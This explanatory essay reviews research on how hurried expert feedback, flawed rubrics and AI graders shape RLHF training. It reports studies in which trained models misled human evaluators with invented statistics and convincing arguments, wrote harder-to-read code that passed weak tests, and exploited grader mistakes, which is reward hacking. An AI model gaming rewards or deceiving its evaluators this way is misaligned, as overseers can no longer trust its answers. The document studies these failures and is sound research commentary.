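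One proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty for agreement that is just large enough to keep sycophancy from increasing. A developer can do this only for a bias it knows about and can measure. If hurried cardiologists consistently favored answers that cite a guideline, developers might not think to look for that bias.

### Answers that convince people without being right

An answer can also earn a high reward because its mistakes are hard to find in the little time people have to check it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF produces such answers. The researchers trained one model to answer questions about the long passages in QuALITY and argue for its choice, and another to write programs.

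They then asked people to judge answers from before and after training without telling them which were which. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes for each question. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests.

These people did not provide the training feedback. One reward model for the questions was trained on public votes from the website Chatbot Arena, and the other on earlier, untimed evaluations of similar arguments. The programming model was rewarded when its program passed the two easiest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

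| Task and training reward | Approval by people | Wrong verdicts | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, earlier evaluations | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness hardly improved. After training, they supported wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments, and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the tests people tended to write. The evaluators spent the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, so they had not become lazier. They were misled even though they earned $3 for a correct verdict on a question and $1.50 for a wrong one.

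The question-answering half of this evidence has serious problems. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that it cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were never given the passages. Training under these conditions could make a model's answers more convincing but could not teach it to answer correctly.

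Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version with full passages and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. When they kept the newer model but withheld the text again, accuracy stayed near chance. They did not repeat the other two versions or the tests on people. They also found milder faults in the programming experiment, including a limit that cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

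Wen and colleagues said the limited information was deliberate, because real evaluators can't read everything either. The original paper doesn't mention this and presents the setup as standard practice. Its figures for the questions are therefore a poor estimate of what happens in a well-built system.

In the repaired experiment, similar training produced a more accurate model when the passage was available but taught the model almost nothing when the passage was missing. A physician who has no time to open the patient's file is in much the same position as a reward model that was not given the passage. Nobody has tested this comparison by training one model on hurried experts' judgments and another on unhurried ones.

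### Errors in rubrics

Rubrics can produce flawed feedback, even though they look safer than overall preferences because they list what an answer needs. An AI grader may give credit that an answer hasn't earned, and the expert who wrote the rubric may have left something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured both problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The Scale AI researchers trained a small model on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong AI grader, then checked the grades against a panel of three frontier models.

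Before training, the weak grader wrongly credited about 10% of the medical criteria and 20% of the science criteria, while the strong grader wrongly credited about 5% of each. During training, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the model had newly satisfied according to its grader, and counted a credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it.

| Grader | Wrong share of new credits, medicine | Wrong share of new credits, science |
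|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

These shares are much higher than the graders' ordinary error rates because training reinforces whatever earns points, including answers that exploit a grader's mistakes. With the weak grader, the model's HealthBench score peaked partway through training and then fell by a quarter of its gain.

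In about 36% of the cases where the grader wrongly gave credit, the answer met only part of a criterion with several requirements. In 35%, the answer only implied the point or did not fully support it. In the remaining 29%, the answer made a related but different claim. Experts can prevent some of these errors by writing a separate, precisely worded criterion for each requirement, but that takes time.

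A stronger grader did not fix gaps in the rubrics. Even when the model was trained with the stronger grader, AI judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges that saw no rubric preferred the original model. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, less relevant and more long-winded.

The chest pain rubric from earlier has the same weakness. It has no penalty for a wrong dose, so an answer could earn all 10 points while giving a dangerous dose of aspirin. Mahmoud and colleagues did not compare rubrics from hurried and unhurried experts, but an expert in a hurry could easily leave out a possible mistake.

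Researchers have proposed several remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random selection of the rubric's criteria at each training step, so the model cannot tailor its answers to a fixed list. This should make the rubric harder to exploit, but it can't add missing criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) addresses the problem closer to its source by trying to repair the rubric before training begins.

### Filtering and automatic checks

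One argument against worrying about flawed judgments is that developers don't have to trust each one. They can filter their data, combine several people's judgments, and check code and mathematics automatically. Models have also improved greatly during the same years that annotators complained of short deadlines and falling pay. If flawed feedback were very harmful, one might expect to see the harm in the models' performance.

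A model's improvement is limited evidence that the feedback used to train it was good. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, training helped even when 45% of the labels were wrong. A developer with poor feedback could therefore see its model improve without knowing how much better it would have been with good feedback. Much of the progress also comes from sources other than expert judgments, such as larger models and tasks that software can check.

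Filtering works well against some errors. Gao and colleagues discarded every pair of answers that their perfect judge scored as close. The threshold that worked well removed more than half of the data, but the trained model improved when the errors were concentrated in close pairs. Filtering did not help when the errors were completely random. A real developer has no perfect judge to identify the close pairs, and discarding them would remove many of the comparisons it hired experts to make. The filter would also miss a habit that annotators share, since a reward model that has learned to favor long answers will favor them with high confidence.

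Other methods try to estimate which labels are wrong. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) added labeling errors that depended on features of the two answers, such as their length. Two standard training methods quickly got worse as errors increased, while a method that learned the pattern of errors held up well. That pattern was artificial, however, and real annotators' errors may be less regular.

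Automatic checks are the strongest remedy where they exist. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for actual correctness instead of an imperfect substitute, it became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. But many checks compare a model's result with an answer written by a person, which can be wrong.

Wrong answers in training data can lower a model's accuracy, although some researchers had concluded that they hardly matter. Their evidence was a study in which training on only wrong answers worked almost as well as training on right ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked that study's mathematics data and found that at least 16% of the "wrong" answers were right. With those removed, the trained model scored 8.5% to 10% below one trained on correct answers, and no better than a model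 rewarded only for putting its answer in the right format. Smaller amounts of error did less harm, lowering the score by about 1.5% when one answer in ten was wrong.

Zhu and Kang then studied real human errors in a dataset that pairs questions with database queries. They reviewed 600 examples and corrected 372 of them. Five models were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones, and a method designed to compensate for wrong answers did not reliably help.

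This is some of the most direct evidence of how much annotators' mistakes harm a model, because the errors were real and the two sets of examples differed only in the corrections. An error rate of 62% is extreme, but expert-written tests such as Humanity's Last Exam also contain many disputed answers.

Software can't check most legal advice or treatment plans in this way. Reasoning skills that a model learns from mathematics may carry over to these fields, but developers have to rely largely on expert judgment to find out whether they do. If the same hurried experts, or others with the same habits, both train and test the model, they will tend to approve what it learned in training, including any mistakes.

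### Whether AI graders inherit experts' errors

AI graders avoid some of the problems with human ones. They can read a long file in seconds, and they aren't paid more for skimming or dropped from a project for working slowly. In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, the strong grader wrongly gave credit about one-seventh as often as the weak one. The panel's members also agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other.

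An AI grader can pick up experts' errors in several ways. It may have learned what a good answer looks like from human comparisons, and it often uses a rubric that an expert wrote. Developers also tend to choose graders that agree with experts, so a grader that correctly disagrees with an expert looks worse. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, strong and weak graders made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions.

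AI graders have some biases more strongly than people do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared human preferences with those of reward models and AI graders on answers altered to be, for example, longer, vaguer or more flattering. The AI graders differed most from people on length and vagueness, and they favored vague and sycophantic answers more than people did. Replacing hurried annotators with AI graders could therefore make these particular problems worse.

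AI graders can also reveal what an expert missed. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, AI judges working without the rubric found that the answers had become less accurate. No physician checked these verdicts, so they may also be wrong. When judges with and without the rubric disagree about an answer, a developer could send it to a physician and pay for enough time to look up the facts.
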